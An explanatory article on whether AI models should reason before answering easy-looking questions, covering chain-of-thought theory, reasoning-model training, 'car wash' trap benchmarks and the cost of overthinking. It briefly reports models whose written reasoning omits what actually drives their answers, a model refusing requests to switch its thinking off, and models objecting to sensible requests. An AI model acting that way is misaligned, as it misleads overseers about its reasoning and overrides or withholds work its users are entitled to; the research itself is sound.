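# Should AI systems deliberate before answering questions that seem easy?

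## What does it mean for an AI system to think before answering?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. Many of these models can either answer a question directly or first write out reasoning for their own use. Writing out the reasoning takes longer and costs more. In many products the model now chooses between the two, and it has to do so based on how the question looks.

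Suppose one person asks an AI system how many centimetres there are in a metre, another asks how many sheep a farmer has left if he had 17 and all but nine died, and a third asks how many paracetamol tablets (acetaminophen in the United States) an adult can take in a day. Each question is short and looks as if it can be answered in a word.

It does for the metre question. In the sheep question, readers may be tempted to subtract nine from 17 and answer eight, but "all but nine died" means nine survived. The obvious answer is also wrong when someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash down the road, since the car has to be there. The standard answer to the paracetamol question is a maximum of eight 500 mg tablets a day, according to NHS Fife (2025), a Scottish health board. But NHS Fife also recommends a smaller dose for people under 50 kg and warns that cough and cold preparations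 often contain paracetamol. If the person said earlier in the conversation that they had been taking a cold remedy since the morning, answering only "eight" is dangerous.

### How writing things down helps a model compute

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, and providers charge by the token. A token is about the size of a short word or part of a longer one. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, estimates that 100 tokens are roughly 75 English words.

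To produce text, the model takes in every token so far and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. An answer of 50 tokens takes 50 runs.

Each run passes the text through the same number of layers, however hard the question is. A model that must answer in the next token can therefore perform only a limited number of operations that build on one another. Suppose someone lines up five cups, swaps pairs of them 200 times and asks for the final order. Computer scientists widely conjecture that no fixed number of layers is enough for this kind of problem once the list of swaps gets long. The model can get around this limit by writing down the order after every swap, because each written order becomes input for the next step, which then has only one swap to handle.

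Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this for transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. A transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision that answers directly can solve only what shallow circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. With T intermediate tokens, it can solve anything that a circuit of T gates can. They also trained small transformers on modular addition, which a machine can do in parallel, and on three tasks that seem to need one step after another, such as composing swaps. On those three, models without written steps needed great depth or failed altogether, while fairly shallow models with written steps succeeded.

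What a transformer can compute also depends on how many steps it takes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that a number of steps that grows only logarithmically with the length of the input adds little, while a number that grows in proportion to the input adds a clear new ability. With no limit on steps, according to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because the tokens it has written serve as the machine's memory.

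None of this matters much for the metre question, where the model only has to recall a fact. It also matters less than one might expect for the sheep question, which needs hardly any computation. A model can easily answer "nine" directly, but it may instead follow the familiar pattern of a subtraction problem. If it writes "17 − 9 = 8" before answering, it can then compare that with the words "all but". Only experiments, not theorems, can show whether it does so.

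### How models learned to do it

The practice started as a way of phrasing requests. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put a few worked examples before each question, and the model imitated them by writing out its own steps, a "chain of thought". This more than doubled the largest models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On the easiest problems they tested, which took a single step, accuracy rose very little or fell.

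In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model it had trained to write reasoning steps without any examples. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 averaged 74% on a 2024 competition for strong American high-school mathematicians, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. Models trained to think before they answer are called reasoning models.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe a few months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its method is reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a reward more frequent. For each problem the model writes 16 attempts, thinking included. A simple rule checks whether the final answer is correct, and another checks that the thinking and the answer stand in their proper places. Each attempt then gets a score relative to the rest of its group:

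score = (reward of this attempt − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

If four of the 16 attempts are right and all have the proper format, each right one scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right attempts more likely, along with the thinking that came before them. Nobody told the model how to reason or for how long. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that learned only in this way, thought for steadily longer as training went on. It began to recheck its work, often using the word "wait", and its accuracy on the same mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

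When all 16 attempts at an easy question succeed, they all earn the same reward under the formula, however long or short their thinking, so this reward gives the model no incentive to be brief. Raschka notes in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* that R1 wrote at length even for simple prompts and had no built-in way to switch the thinking off. He adds that most of today's language models have gone through similar training, though developers have since found ways to limit the length.

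### Thinking without deliberation

A model's thinking is the text it writes for itself before its answer, and anyone with access to the token count can measure how much there is. Deliberation is thinking that weighs considerations and can change the answer. A model can write a lot of thinking that contains very little deliberation.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested whether two models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, were still working out an answer as they wrote their thinking or had already settled on one. They interrupted the thinking at various points and forced the model to answer immediately. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from the model's internal activity, and had another model read the thinking so far and judge whether it had reached an answer. On MMLU-Redux, a collection of exam questions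 that mostly call for recall, the probes and the forced answers were highly accurate from early on, well before the model reading the text could identify an answer. The model being tested had in effect settled on an answer but kept writing as if it had not. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged gradually, though this was clearer in DeepSeek-R1 than in GPT-OSS. Stopping as soon as a probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the recall questions and 30% on the science questions, at similar accuracy.

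Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with a finer-grained test in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?* They slightly altered the numbers in single steps of a model's thinking and measured how much its confidence in the final answer changed. For Kimi-K2.6, a very large open model, over 30% of the steps on a mathematics benchmark made almost no difference. A useful check can also leave the answer unchanged if it finds no error. But in one example, they corrupted the earlier steps and left a correct check in place, and the model ignored the check and answered wrongly.

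Extra tokens can help even when they contain no reasoning. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that on certain artificial tasks, a row of meaningless dots can match a written chain of thought, because the model still computes something at each dot. But when Wei and colleagues tried dots on ordinary mathematics problems, performance was about the same as without them. The words a model writes also don't fully explain its decisions. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, says in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) that models "very often" base decisions on factors that their thinking never mentions.

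So a long stretch of thinking is poor evidence that a model has considered anything. For the sheep question, the useful part would be when the model returns to the wording and revises its answer. Such moments do seem informative, since Boppana and colleagues found backtracking and sudden realisations almost exclusively in responses where the model's internal confidence also shifted considerably.

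### Looking easy and being easy

A question is easy for a system if the system's direct answer is reliably right and safe, which depends on the system as well as the question. When Boppana and colleagues compared models of different sizes on the same recall questions, they could predict the largest model's final answer from probes almost as soon as it started thinking. For the smallest model, the probes' accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the thinking.

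People can also easily misjudge how hard a question is for an AI system. Anthropic gave "what day is it today?" as an example of a question people answer almost instantly, unlike a cryptic crossword. A language model can't answer this question unless the software around it supplies the date, and a fluent guess would look the same as an answer based on knowledge.

Looks and reality can therefore combine in four ways:

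| | Easy | Not easy |
|---|---|---|
| Looks easy | How many centimetres are in a metre? | The sheep; the paracetamol dose after a cold remedy |
| Looks hard | What is 48,317 × 2,906 × 0 × 771? | A cryptic crossword; a bug in a complex program |

In adaptive thinking, the model itself decides whether to think before answering a question, and how much. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude assesses the complexity of each request and might answer a simple factual question without thinking. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar default. OpenAI's models also use fewer tokens on simpler tasks, although GPT-6.2 Astra rejects requests to turn thinking off. Developers can also adjust how much a model thinks by setting an effort level, or use a router, a separate component that sends each question to either a faster model or one that thinks more.

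The person or system doing the triage sees only the left-hand labels of the table, so it can make two kinds of mistake. It can assign thinking to a question that needed none, like the long multiplication with a zero in it. Thinking that continues after it has stopped improving the answer is called overthinking, and it does real harm if it turns a right answer into a wrong one. Triage can also let a question through without the thought it needed, which is called underthinking. Needless thinking is easier to notice because it delays the answer and adds to the bill. When needed thinking is missing, the person who asked sees only a short, confident answer and may have no way of telling that it is wrong.

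### Why an easy-looking question might deserve thought, and why it might not

One reason is that a system may confidently give the obvious answer when the right answer is different, as in the sheep example, and readers can't detect the mistake from the reply's tone.

A question that seems easy can also be ambiguous. "How many fluid ounces are in a pint?" seems as simple as the question about the metre, but the answer is 16 in the United States and 20 in Britain. Either answer can be right, but the model goes wrong if it assumes a country without noticing that it has done so.

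A correct answer can also carry a risk of harm. "Eight tablets" correctly states the usual limit and is enough for most adults who ask. But it isn't enough for the person with the cold remedy, because NHS 111 Wales' *Paracetamol for adults* tells patients not to combine paracetamol with other medicines that contain it. The model has to connect the cold remedy, mentioned elsewhere in the conversation, with a question that doesn't refer to it.

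One argument against thinking about such questions is that most questions that seem simple are simple. People ask for conversions, spellings and capital cities, and a model that looked for a trap in each would be slow and tiresome. A model could also protect people without thinking first. The NHS handles the cold-remedy problem by printing the same warning for everybody, and a model could learn to include that warning in a direct answer, though a general warning is weaker than telling a particular person that they have already taken some.

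Thinking before answering adds delay and expense. The uses that OpenAI considers suitable for no reasoning include voice assistants, where a pause is awkward, and sorting items into categories. For developers who find that Claude thinks too often, Anthropic's guide suggests an instruction that ends "When in doubt, respond directly." A sample record in the same guide shows a response of 348 tokens, of which 312 were thinking, which made the output nearly ten times as expensive. The amount is still very small. At the $20 per million output tokens that Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* model page lists for Claude Opus 5.5, those 312 tokens cost about 0.6 cents, or about $6 million over a billion requests. Ignoring the delay, and assuming that thinking never turns a right answer into a wrong one, thinking of that length pays for itself if, in every thousand questions, it prevents one mistake that would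 have cost more than about $6.

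## How often do easy-looking questions catch AI systems out?

In February 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon asked four AI assistants about washing a car at a car wash 50 metres away: "Should I walk or drive?" *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, even though the car had to be at the car wash to be washed. The post soon reached Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, where it drew 943 comments.

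In this very pure trap question, the short distance suggests an answer that one unstated fact makes wrong. Researchers have since used it and hundreds of similar questions to measure how often such traps mislead models. Many models from 2025 and early 2026 were often misled, and a few hardly ever were. These tests don't measure how often people ask such questions.

### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

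The first large test came from Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service. Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, reports that 11 of the 53 models chose "drive" when Opper asked them once. Opper then asked each model ten more times:

| Result over ten tries | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
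| Sometimes right | 15 | GPT-5 (7 of 10), Kimi K2.5 (5 of 10), GPT-OSS 120B (1 of 10) |
| Always wrong | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, every Llama and Mistral model |

The boundaries between these groups are rough, because a model that is right 90% of the time has about a 35% chance of getting ten out of ten. But the repeats showed that some correct answers had been lucky. Perplexity's Sonar had answered "drive" on the single try, arguing that walking burns calories and that producing food pollutes. In the next ten runs it made the same argument and concluded "walk" every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the opposite mistake in one run, when it mentioned that the car might need to go through the wash but still recommended walking.

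Opper also had a polling company, Rapidata, put the question to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive". Seven of the models did better, and GPT-5 did about as well. The people were choosing between two buttons and had no reason to care about the answer, so the figure probably understates how well they would do if they actually had a car to wash. Psychologists have long known that people miss trick questions they are able to solve.

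The format may have affected the models' answers too. They had to choose between "walk" and "drive", so they couldn't ask where the car was or give a conditional answer. They also had to fill in a field for their reasoning, but Wunderlich doesn't specify whether it came before or after the choice, and reasoning that comes afterwards can't change the choice. Opper left every model on its provider's default settings, which differ in how much thinking they allow.

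Opper also has a commercial interest in the result, because the article recommends "context engineering" (supplying a model with examples and background information) and Opper sells tools for it. But the test is easy to repeat, and the company published the data from every run.

### Is the question ambiguous?

Some people who saw the viral posts complained that the question gave the models too little information, according to IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*. The question doesn't specify where the car is. Somebody whose car is in the driveway would hardly need to ask, so a listener who takes the question as sincere might assume the car is already at the car wash, in which case "walk" is a sensible answer.

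This probably explains some of the wrong answers, but there are two reasons to doubt that it explains most of them. First, according to Wunderlich, the reasons models gave for walking were that the distance was short and that walking saves fuel and is better for the environment. They generally didn't assume that the car was already there. Second, Jo tested the point more directly by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was at home and that her Honda Civic was in the driveway. This raised the number of trials in which the model recommended driving from none of 20 to six of 20, but it still got the other 14 wrong.

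A clearer question might help more. Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away*, a later poll, asked six models whether to walk or "take my car". All six chose the car, including Kimi K2.5 and Sonar Pro, which had answered correctly only five and four times out of ten in the first test. The new wording presents the car as something to bring along. But the models could also have come across the original question by then. Sonar Pro's answer discussed the "AI car wash test" and listed models that pass it. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher at IBM, said "It's been learned," so people can no longer catch models out with this example.

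So a right answer to this question is no longer good evidence that a model has noticed its structure. A better test needs new questions with the same structure, and a way to tell whether a model has noticed that structure or has just learned to favour driving.

### Why a model that always says "drive" passes

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out a flaw in the usual way of testing for this. A typical test contains only questions with a hidden requirement, such as the need to bring the car, so a model that always recommends driving would get full marks.

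The remedy is to ask two versions of each question, only one of which has the requirement, or "constraint". For example, someone who wants their car washed has to take it to the car wash, but someone who wants to buy a gift card there can leave the car at home. A model that has understood the situation will recommend driving in the first version and walking in the second, while a model that is simply biased towards driving will recommend it in both.

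Li and colleagues call the option that respects the constraint the constraint-heavy choice. In the car-wash question this is driving. They then define a model's selectivity, S, as a difference between two probabilities:

S = P(constraint-heavy choice when the constraint applies) − P(constraint-heavy choice when it does not)

A perfect model has a selectivity of 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always recommends driving has a selectivity of 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always recommends walking has a selectivity of 0 − 0 = 0. The usual test would score the always-drive model 100% and the always-walk model 0%, although neither model's answer depends on what the person wants to do.

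### Varying the distance

Before testing models on such pairs, Li and colleagues looked closely at how seven open models respond to the original question. The models were five from Alibaba's Qwen family and OpenAI's GPT-OSS in two sizes. Instead of letting each model write an answer, they added the word "Final:" after the question and read off the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. This measures a direct answer. Their score is

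s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

so a positive score favours walking. At 100 metres, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six phrasings of the question. Their average scores ran from 2.2, which means that "walk" was about nine times as probable as "drive", to 13.8, or about a million times. They did little better when the car needed petrol or a new tyre. Over all three situations, these six models favoured the right answer in 9 of 108 cases.

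The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for the car wash and for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. If a model had treated the need for the car as decisive, its car-wash score would have stayed below zero at every distance. Instead, the score fell as the distance grew, much as it did for coffee. Changing the errand from coffee to the car wash only lowered the score by a roughly constant amount across distances.

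Qwen3-32B favoured walking to a coffee shop until the distance reached 5 kilometres, and walking to a car wash until it reached 2 kilometres. Washing the car counted as a reason to drive, but below 2 kilometres the short distance outweighed it.

The larger GPT-OSS model, with 120 billion parameters, favoured driving to the car wash at every distance. It would pass the usual test, but its car-wash score also fell as the distance grew. The model had only a weak preference for walking, even for coffee 10 metres away, so a small push towards driving was enough to make it favour driving to the car wash.

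Li and colleagues support their reading with correlations of at least 0.80 between the two curves in every model and situation. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two curves that fall steadily will correlate strongly. The better evidence is that no model's car-wash curve was flat.

The larger GPT-OSS model's result also depends on how the question is asked. In Opper's test, which required it to give reasoning along with its choice, it recommended driving in only one of ten tries. The two tests differed in too many other ways to attribute the different results to the reasoning requirement.

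### A broader set of everyday questions

To find out whether the problem goes beyond cars, Li and colleagues wrote the 500-prompt Heuristic Override Benchmark and ran 14 models on it. Each prompt presents a situation with a tempting feature, such as a short distance or a low price, and most include a hidden constraint. For instance, an object may have to be at the destination, or a shop may be closed or not offer the service.

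On the 142 basic questions in which a hidden constraint applied, the models answered correctly 84.2% of the time on average. Scores ranged from 70.6% for the larger GPT-OSS model to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5.

Average accuracy was only 61.5% on questions of the car-wash type, where an object had to be at the destination, compared with 82% to 93% for the other kinds of constraint. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 60% on this type, and Llama 4 Scout scored 29%. On 19 situations that came in three versions, average accuracy rose from 70% when the wording made the wrong answer most tempting to 84% when it made it least tempting.

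The benchmark also has versions with the constraint removed, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on those. This could mean these models were choosing the cautious option by habit. But the two versions often differed in more than the constraint. When the researchers checked 100 pairs, only four were close enough in length and wording for a fair comparison.

### One hundred matched pairs

Li and colleagues therefore built a stricter benchmark, CORE-100, with 100 situations in which a very small edit removes the constraint. In one, the edit changes "couch", which a person can't carry home on foot, to "lamp", which they can. Five people judged each version separately. The team kept a pair of versions only if at least four of the five agreed on the better choice in each version and the edit reversed that choice. The team set these rules before running any model.

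In July 2026 they gave the pairs to ten models, asking each question seven times. Some of the results, with selectivity in the last column, were:

| | Constraint-heavy choice when the constraint applies | Same choice when it does not | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
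| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
| A model that always makes this choice | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

The usual test would rank Claude Opus 4.6 first, since it never missed a constraint. But in 18% of cases it applied a constraint that wasn't there, so its selectivity is 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, which puts it fourth. GPT-5.4's selectivity is 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. All ten models applied an absent constraint more often than they missed a real one, so the usual test overstated how well they all did.

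The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose a fairer score is the average of a model's accuracy on the two versions. The usual score then exceeds the fairer one by

½ × (rate of applying absent constraints − rate of missing real ones)

For GPT-5.4 that is ½ × (0.306 − 0.084), or about 11 percentage points.

Only DeepSeek V4 Pro was more selective than the human raters, at 0.867. The comparison favors the raters because their own agreement determined which pairs stayed in the benchmark. A new group of people would probably score lower.

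Selectivity also weights the two mistakes equally, though one is often worse than the other. Driving 50 metres to buy a gift card wastes a little petrol, while walking to a car wash without the car defeats the purpose of the trip. A developer might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6's mistakes to those of a model that misses constraints. But a model that is cautious by default may still miss a constraint when its default answer violates it.

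On the 16 pairs of the car-wash type, the models still often missed the constraint, choosing correctly 73% of the time when it applied, compared with at least 92% for each of the other types. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro got all of these right, but GPT-5.4 got only 47% right. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the models recommended driving 46% of the time on average.

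AI systems that grade answers can make the same mistake. Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a note describing the hidden constraint and had it grade a sample of the responses. When the edit had removed that constraint, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers as wrong. When given only the question, the correct answer and the response, it agreed with the automatic scoring every time.

### Does it help to ask for reasoning?

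Li and colleagues tested whether telling models to reason first keeps them from falling for traps by answering too quickly. They tried three prompts on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek R1 and the larger GPT-OSS. "Think step by step" changed selectivity by at most 0.013 in either direction. The other two prompts asked the models to list the conditions for achieving the goal, or to break the goal into steps. Across the 12 combinations of model and prompt, the only improvement that survived correction for multiple tests was a 0.04 rise in DeepSeek R1's selectivity when it was asked to break down the goal.

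Some prompts made a model more likely to assume a constraint but no better at telling whether one existed. Prompting GPT-5.4 to list conditions made it apply constraints that weren't there more often, by about five percentage points, and barely changed how often it caught real ones. Prompting DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the main object or place was unavailable had a much larger effect, lowering its selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53.

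These results do not show that thinking is useless. The models ran at their default reasoning settings, and some, such as DeepSeek R1, think before answering whether or not the prompt asks them to. For those models, the experiment compared thinking with thinking plus an instruction to think, while models that don't think by default just got a slightly longer prompt. The latter also had little room to reason before answering, because the required format put the answer on the first line. To measure the effect of thinking, researchers would need to run the same model with thinking on and off.

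Small experiments by Jo, who works on an interview-coaching product, suggest that the order matters. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of six prompts. With no added instructions, or with only an instruction to act as an expert adviser, it never recommended driving, which is the right answer. When Jo told it to describe the situation, the task, the action and the result in turn, it recommended driving in 17 of 20 trials. When Jo also gave it details about the user and further background, it was right every time.

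Stating the task seemed to be the step that mattered. The model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successful trials, and as getting the person there in the three failures. Once it had written down the right goal, its later words could follow from that goal. The model also seems to have had the relevant information all along. After answering "walk" to the plain question, it corrected itself in 19 of 20 trials when Jo asked how the car would get washed, though that question gives away much of the answer.

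The same four steps worked less well inside a longer prompt. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the question right in all 100 trials with the short prompt. Jo then put the steps into the coaching product's real instructions, which ran to more than 60 lines and told the model to lead with specifics. The model was right in none of 20 trials with one user profile, and in six with another. In one response it began with "Short answer: Walk." and only then worked through the four steps, correctly identifying that the car had to be there.

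Thinking was off in these trials, so the model could reason only in its visible answer. A model that thinks separately could in principle work out the problem first and still begin its reply with a short answer. Jo also didn't test the newer model without the four steps, so its perfect score may owe little to them. Neither study included a version in which walking was right, so the prompts may have led the model to check what the trip was for, or just made it more likely to recommend driving.

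### Newer models and harder traps

Li and colleagues tested models from July 2026 or earlier. For newer ones, the closest results come from SimpleBench, a benchmark of everyday reasoning that includes trick questions. It has 213 questions with six options each, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*. The standard prompt tells models to pick the most realistic answer, and tells those without built-in reasoning to think step by step.

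Scores on SimpleBench have risen quickly. An older leaderboard in its paper, *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models*, lists OpenAI's o1-preview at 41.7% and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 76.4%. Doroshenko, who tracks benchmark records, listed a new high of 81.9% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. By late 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, according to the website Tabbit.

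Both scores are slightly above the human average of 83.7%, but that average comes from only nine people who answered 25 questions each. With 225 answers in all, it is uncertain by about five points either way, even before allowing for differences between the people. The best models therefore score about the same as this small group and still miss about one question in seven. Tabbit notes that the results don't include Fable 5.1's effort level, so they don't show how much thinking the score required.

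Strong models still fail much more often on other questions. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, built a set of 1,145 requests that are physically or practically impossible but include numbers that make them look like calculation problems. For example, a user might give prices and distances and ask for the cheapest way to refuel a battery-electric car at a petrol station. To succeed, a model had to point out the impossibility and decline to carry out the plan. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 54.8% of the time and GPT-5.5 45.5%. Eight of the 12 models scored below 30%, and models failed more often when requests contained more numbers.

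Models also failed after noticing the trap. In 44% of cases, GLM-5.1, a Chinese open model, recognised that the request was impossible but went along with it anyway. This may be better for the user than a reply that doesn't mention the problem, but it also means that a model can identify the right objection without changing its answer.

These scores are low partly by design. Wu and colleagues tried candidate questions on four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and rewrote those whose trap the models noticed. They kept only questions that had caused a failure, and all four models then took the final test. Telling models to check first whether a task was feasible raised scores considerably, but the researchers had no matching set of feasible requests. As with GPT-5.4's lists of conditions, a better score on traps could come with more objections to sensible requests.

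### How common are traps in real use?

These percentages are failure rates on questions chosen because they contain a trap, so they don't measure how often ordinary questions catch models out. Wu and colleagues state that their benchmark is not meant to estimate how often such failures happen in everyday use. Li and colleagues' pairs are less extreme, but the researchers also selected the situations they cover, and an AI model helped draft the wording.

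To get from one number to the other, one has to multiply:

share of questions answered wrongly because of a trap = share of questions with a trap × share of traps missed

GPT-5.4 missed 8% of traps across the 100 pairs. At that rate, a model would miss traps in eight of every thousand questions if one question in ten contained a trap, and in eight of every 100,000 if one in a thousand did. If thinking cost 0.62 cents a question, as in the earlier example, and prevented all these mistakes, it would save money only if the average mistake cost more than about 78 cents in the first case or about $78 in the second.

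The tests estimate only how often AI systems fall for a trap, and the estimates vary widely with the type of trap and the wording. Estimating how often easy-looking questions contain a trap would require drawing questions at random from real conversations and having people check the easy-looking ones. Counting users' complaints wouldn't be enough, because a person who doesn't spot the trap has no reason to complain until they act on the answer and it turns out to be wrong.

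## Does thinking improve answers to easy questions or make them worse?

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on the same easy questions with thinking switched on and off. All six got slightly more questions right with thinking on, but five of them were already right about 96% of the time or more without it, and each extra correct answer took tens of thousands of thinking tokens. Other researchers have found questions on which longer thinking lowers accuracy, though they designed or chose many of those questions for that purpose.

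### A benchmark with an easy half and a hard half

Aggarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, wanted a single score that would penalise both overthinking and underthinking.

For the easy half, the researchers had Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model without a thinking mode, write simple questions and answers in 72 fields, from history to veterinary medicine. One question was how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is. Filtering left 1,327 of these general questions, to which they added 133 problems from the two easiest levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students.

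The hard half contains 11 kinds of puzzle, with 50 questions each, and 60 competition mathematics problems. They come from a pool of 100 kinds of puzzle and four mathematics benchmarks, narrowed to those on which a very small model that thinks, Qwen3-1.7B, clearly beat a model more than 100 times its size that answered without thinking. The puzzles include mazes and positions from the board game Go, but also counting the letters in a text and simplifying fractions, which look easy to most people, so both halves contain easy-looking questions.

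On the easy half, a wrong answer earns nothing, and a correct answer loses credit for each thinking token:

credit for a correct answer = 1 − (thinking tokens ÷ 1,000), but never less than 0

A correct answer after 300 thinking tokens earns 0.7, and one after 1,000 or more earns nothing. On the hard half, only accuracy counts. The overall score combines the two:

overall score = 2 × easy × hard ÷ (easy + hard)

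This stays close to the lower of the two scores, so a model can't make up for failing one half by excelling at the other. The best of the 33 entries were OpenAI's o3, at 71.1%, and its open model GPT-OSS 120B, at 68.3%. The entries cover 27 models, because the six that can switch thinking on and off appear once in each mode.

The token penalty can outweigh large gains in accuracy. With thinking on, Qwen3-235B was more accurate on both the easy and hard halves, and its accuracy on the hard half rose from 19% to 56%. But its overall score fell from 32% to 23%, because it used so many tokens on most of the easy questions it got right that those answers earned little or no credit. Whether the penalty is fair depends on how much the user minds waiting and paying for the extra thinking.

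### Six models with thinking on and off

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that thinking models often write hundreds of tokens on the simplest questions "without improving performance". Their own results for the easy half don't quite support this:

| | Accuracy, thinking off | Accuracy, thinking on | Thinking tokens per question | Tokens per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.4% | 99.3% | 706 | 37,000 |
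| Qwen3-235B | 96.9% | 98.3% | 1,632 | 117,000 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.3% | 97.9% | 1,415 | 88,000 |
| Qwen3-14B | 96.7% | 98.3% | 1,373 | 86,000 |
| Qwen3-8B | 95.9% | 98.1% | 1,588 | 72,000 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 89.0% | 93.8% | 1,519 | 32,000 |

The last column is the number of thinking tokens per question divided by the gain in accuracy. Over 1,000 questions, Claude Sonnet 4 would write 706,000 thinking tokens and get 19 more answers right, or about 37,000 tokens per extra correct answer. At the earlier examples' price of $20 per million tokens, each extra correct answer would cost about 74 cents for Claude Sonnet 4 and $2.33 for Qwen3-235B. Claude Sonnet 4's gain of 1.9 points removed almost three quarters of its errors.

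The average of 706 tokens is also misleading, because Claude Sonnet 4 must have answered most questions after much less thinking and written far more than 1,000 tokens for a few. If it had written 706 tokens for every question, its token-adjusted score would have been about 29%, but it was 71.3%.

The gains are small enough that chance matters. The 133 mathematics problems make up only 9% of the easy half, but the published figures fit together only if these problems count for half of the accuracy score. This makes the score less precise than one would expect from 1,460 questions. If accuracy was the same on both kinds of question and the two modes were independent samples, the 95% margin of error is about 1.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4's gain and 1.9 points for Qwen3-235B's. Claude Sonnet 4's gain is then probably real, but it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 3.5 points, so an extra correct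 answer could take anywhere from 20,000 to more than 200,000 tokens. Qwen3-235B's gain could be due to chance. The true margins are probably narrower, because each model answered the same questions in both modes, eight times over.

The researchers' claim holds up better for the general questions alone. On these questions, thinking raised accuracy by 3.7 points for the smallest Qwen model and 0.9 for the 8B model, but changed it by less than half a point for the three larger ones. Qwen3-235B gained 0.2 points, which may not be a real improvement. It wrote roughly 950 thinking tokens per question, or about 475,000 for each extra correct answer. Most of its overall improvement must therefore have come from mathematics, where it solved three or four more of the 133 problems. Aggarwal and colleagues don't give the same breakdown for Claude Sonnet 4.

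### Which questions the easy half leaves out

All of these results depend on how the researchers chose the questions. Llama 4 Maverick wrote each question and a reference answer, then answered the question eight more times. The researchers kept a question only if the same model judged that all eight answers matched the reference.

This is a strict filter. If a model gives the reference answer 90% of the time, its chance of doing so eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If it does so half the time, the chance is 0.4%. The filter therefore removes most ambiguous questions, because the model would interpret them differently on different tries. It also removes trap questions that the model gets wrong only some of the time, which are the ones where a little thought might help most.

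A trick question that the model gets wrong every time could still enter the benchmark, with the wrong answer as the reference. If Llama 4 Maverick had written the sheep question and answered "eight" on every try, the benchmark would mark "nine" as wrong, and a model that thought carefully would lose credit. This was probably rare, since the researchers had asked for questions that need at most 20 tokens of thinking.

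Because the filter removed many questions that only look easy, the easy half measures what thinking adds when a model is already reliable without it, not what it adds on easy-looking questions in general.

### Attempts to improve the balance

Aggarwal and colleagues also tried to reduce overthinking without causing underthinking. They tested all three of their approaches (training, routing and prompting) on Qwen3-8B:

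| Qwen3-8B | Thinking tokens, easy half | Accuracy, easy half | Accuracy, hard half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking on | 1,588 | 98.1% | 47.7% |
| Thinking off | 0 | 95.9% | 14.0% |
| Trained with a reward that depends on length (L1) | 867 | 97.5% | 34.6% |
| Merged with a model that writes less | 1,024 | 97.6% | 46.5% |
| Router chooses the mode | 900 | 97.6% | 43.8% |
| Told not to overthink | 1,233 | 97.8% | 46.4% |
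| Told to give only the answer | 1,247 | 98.1% | 48.4% |

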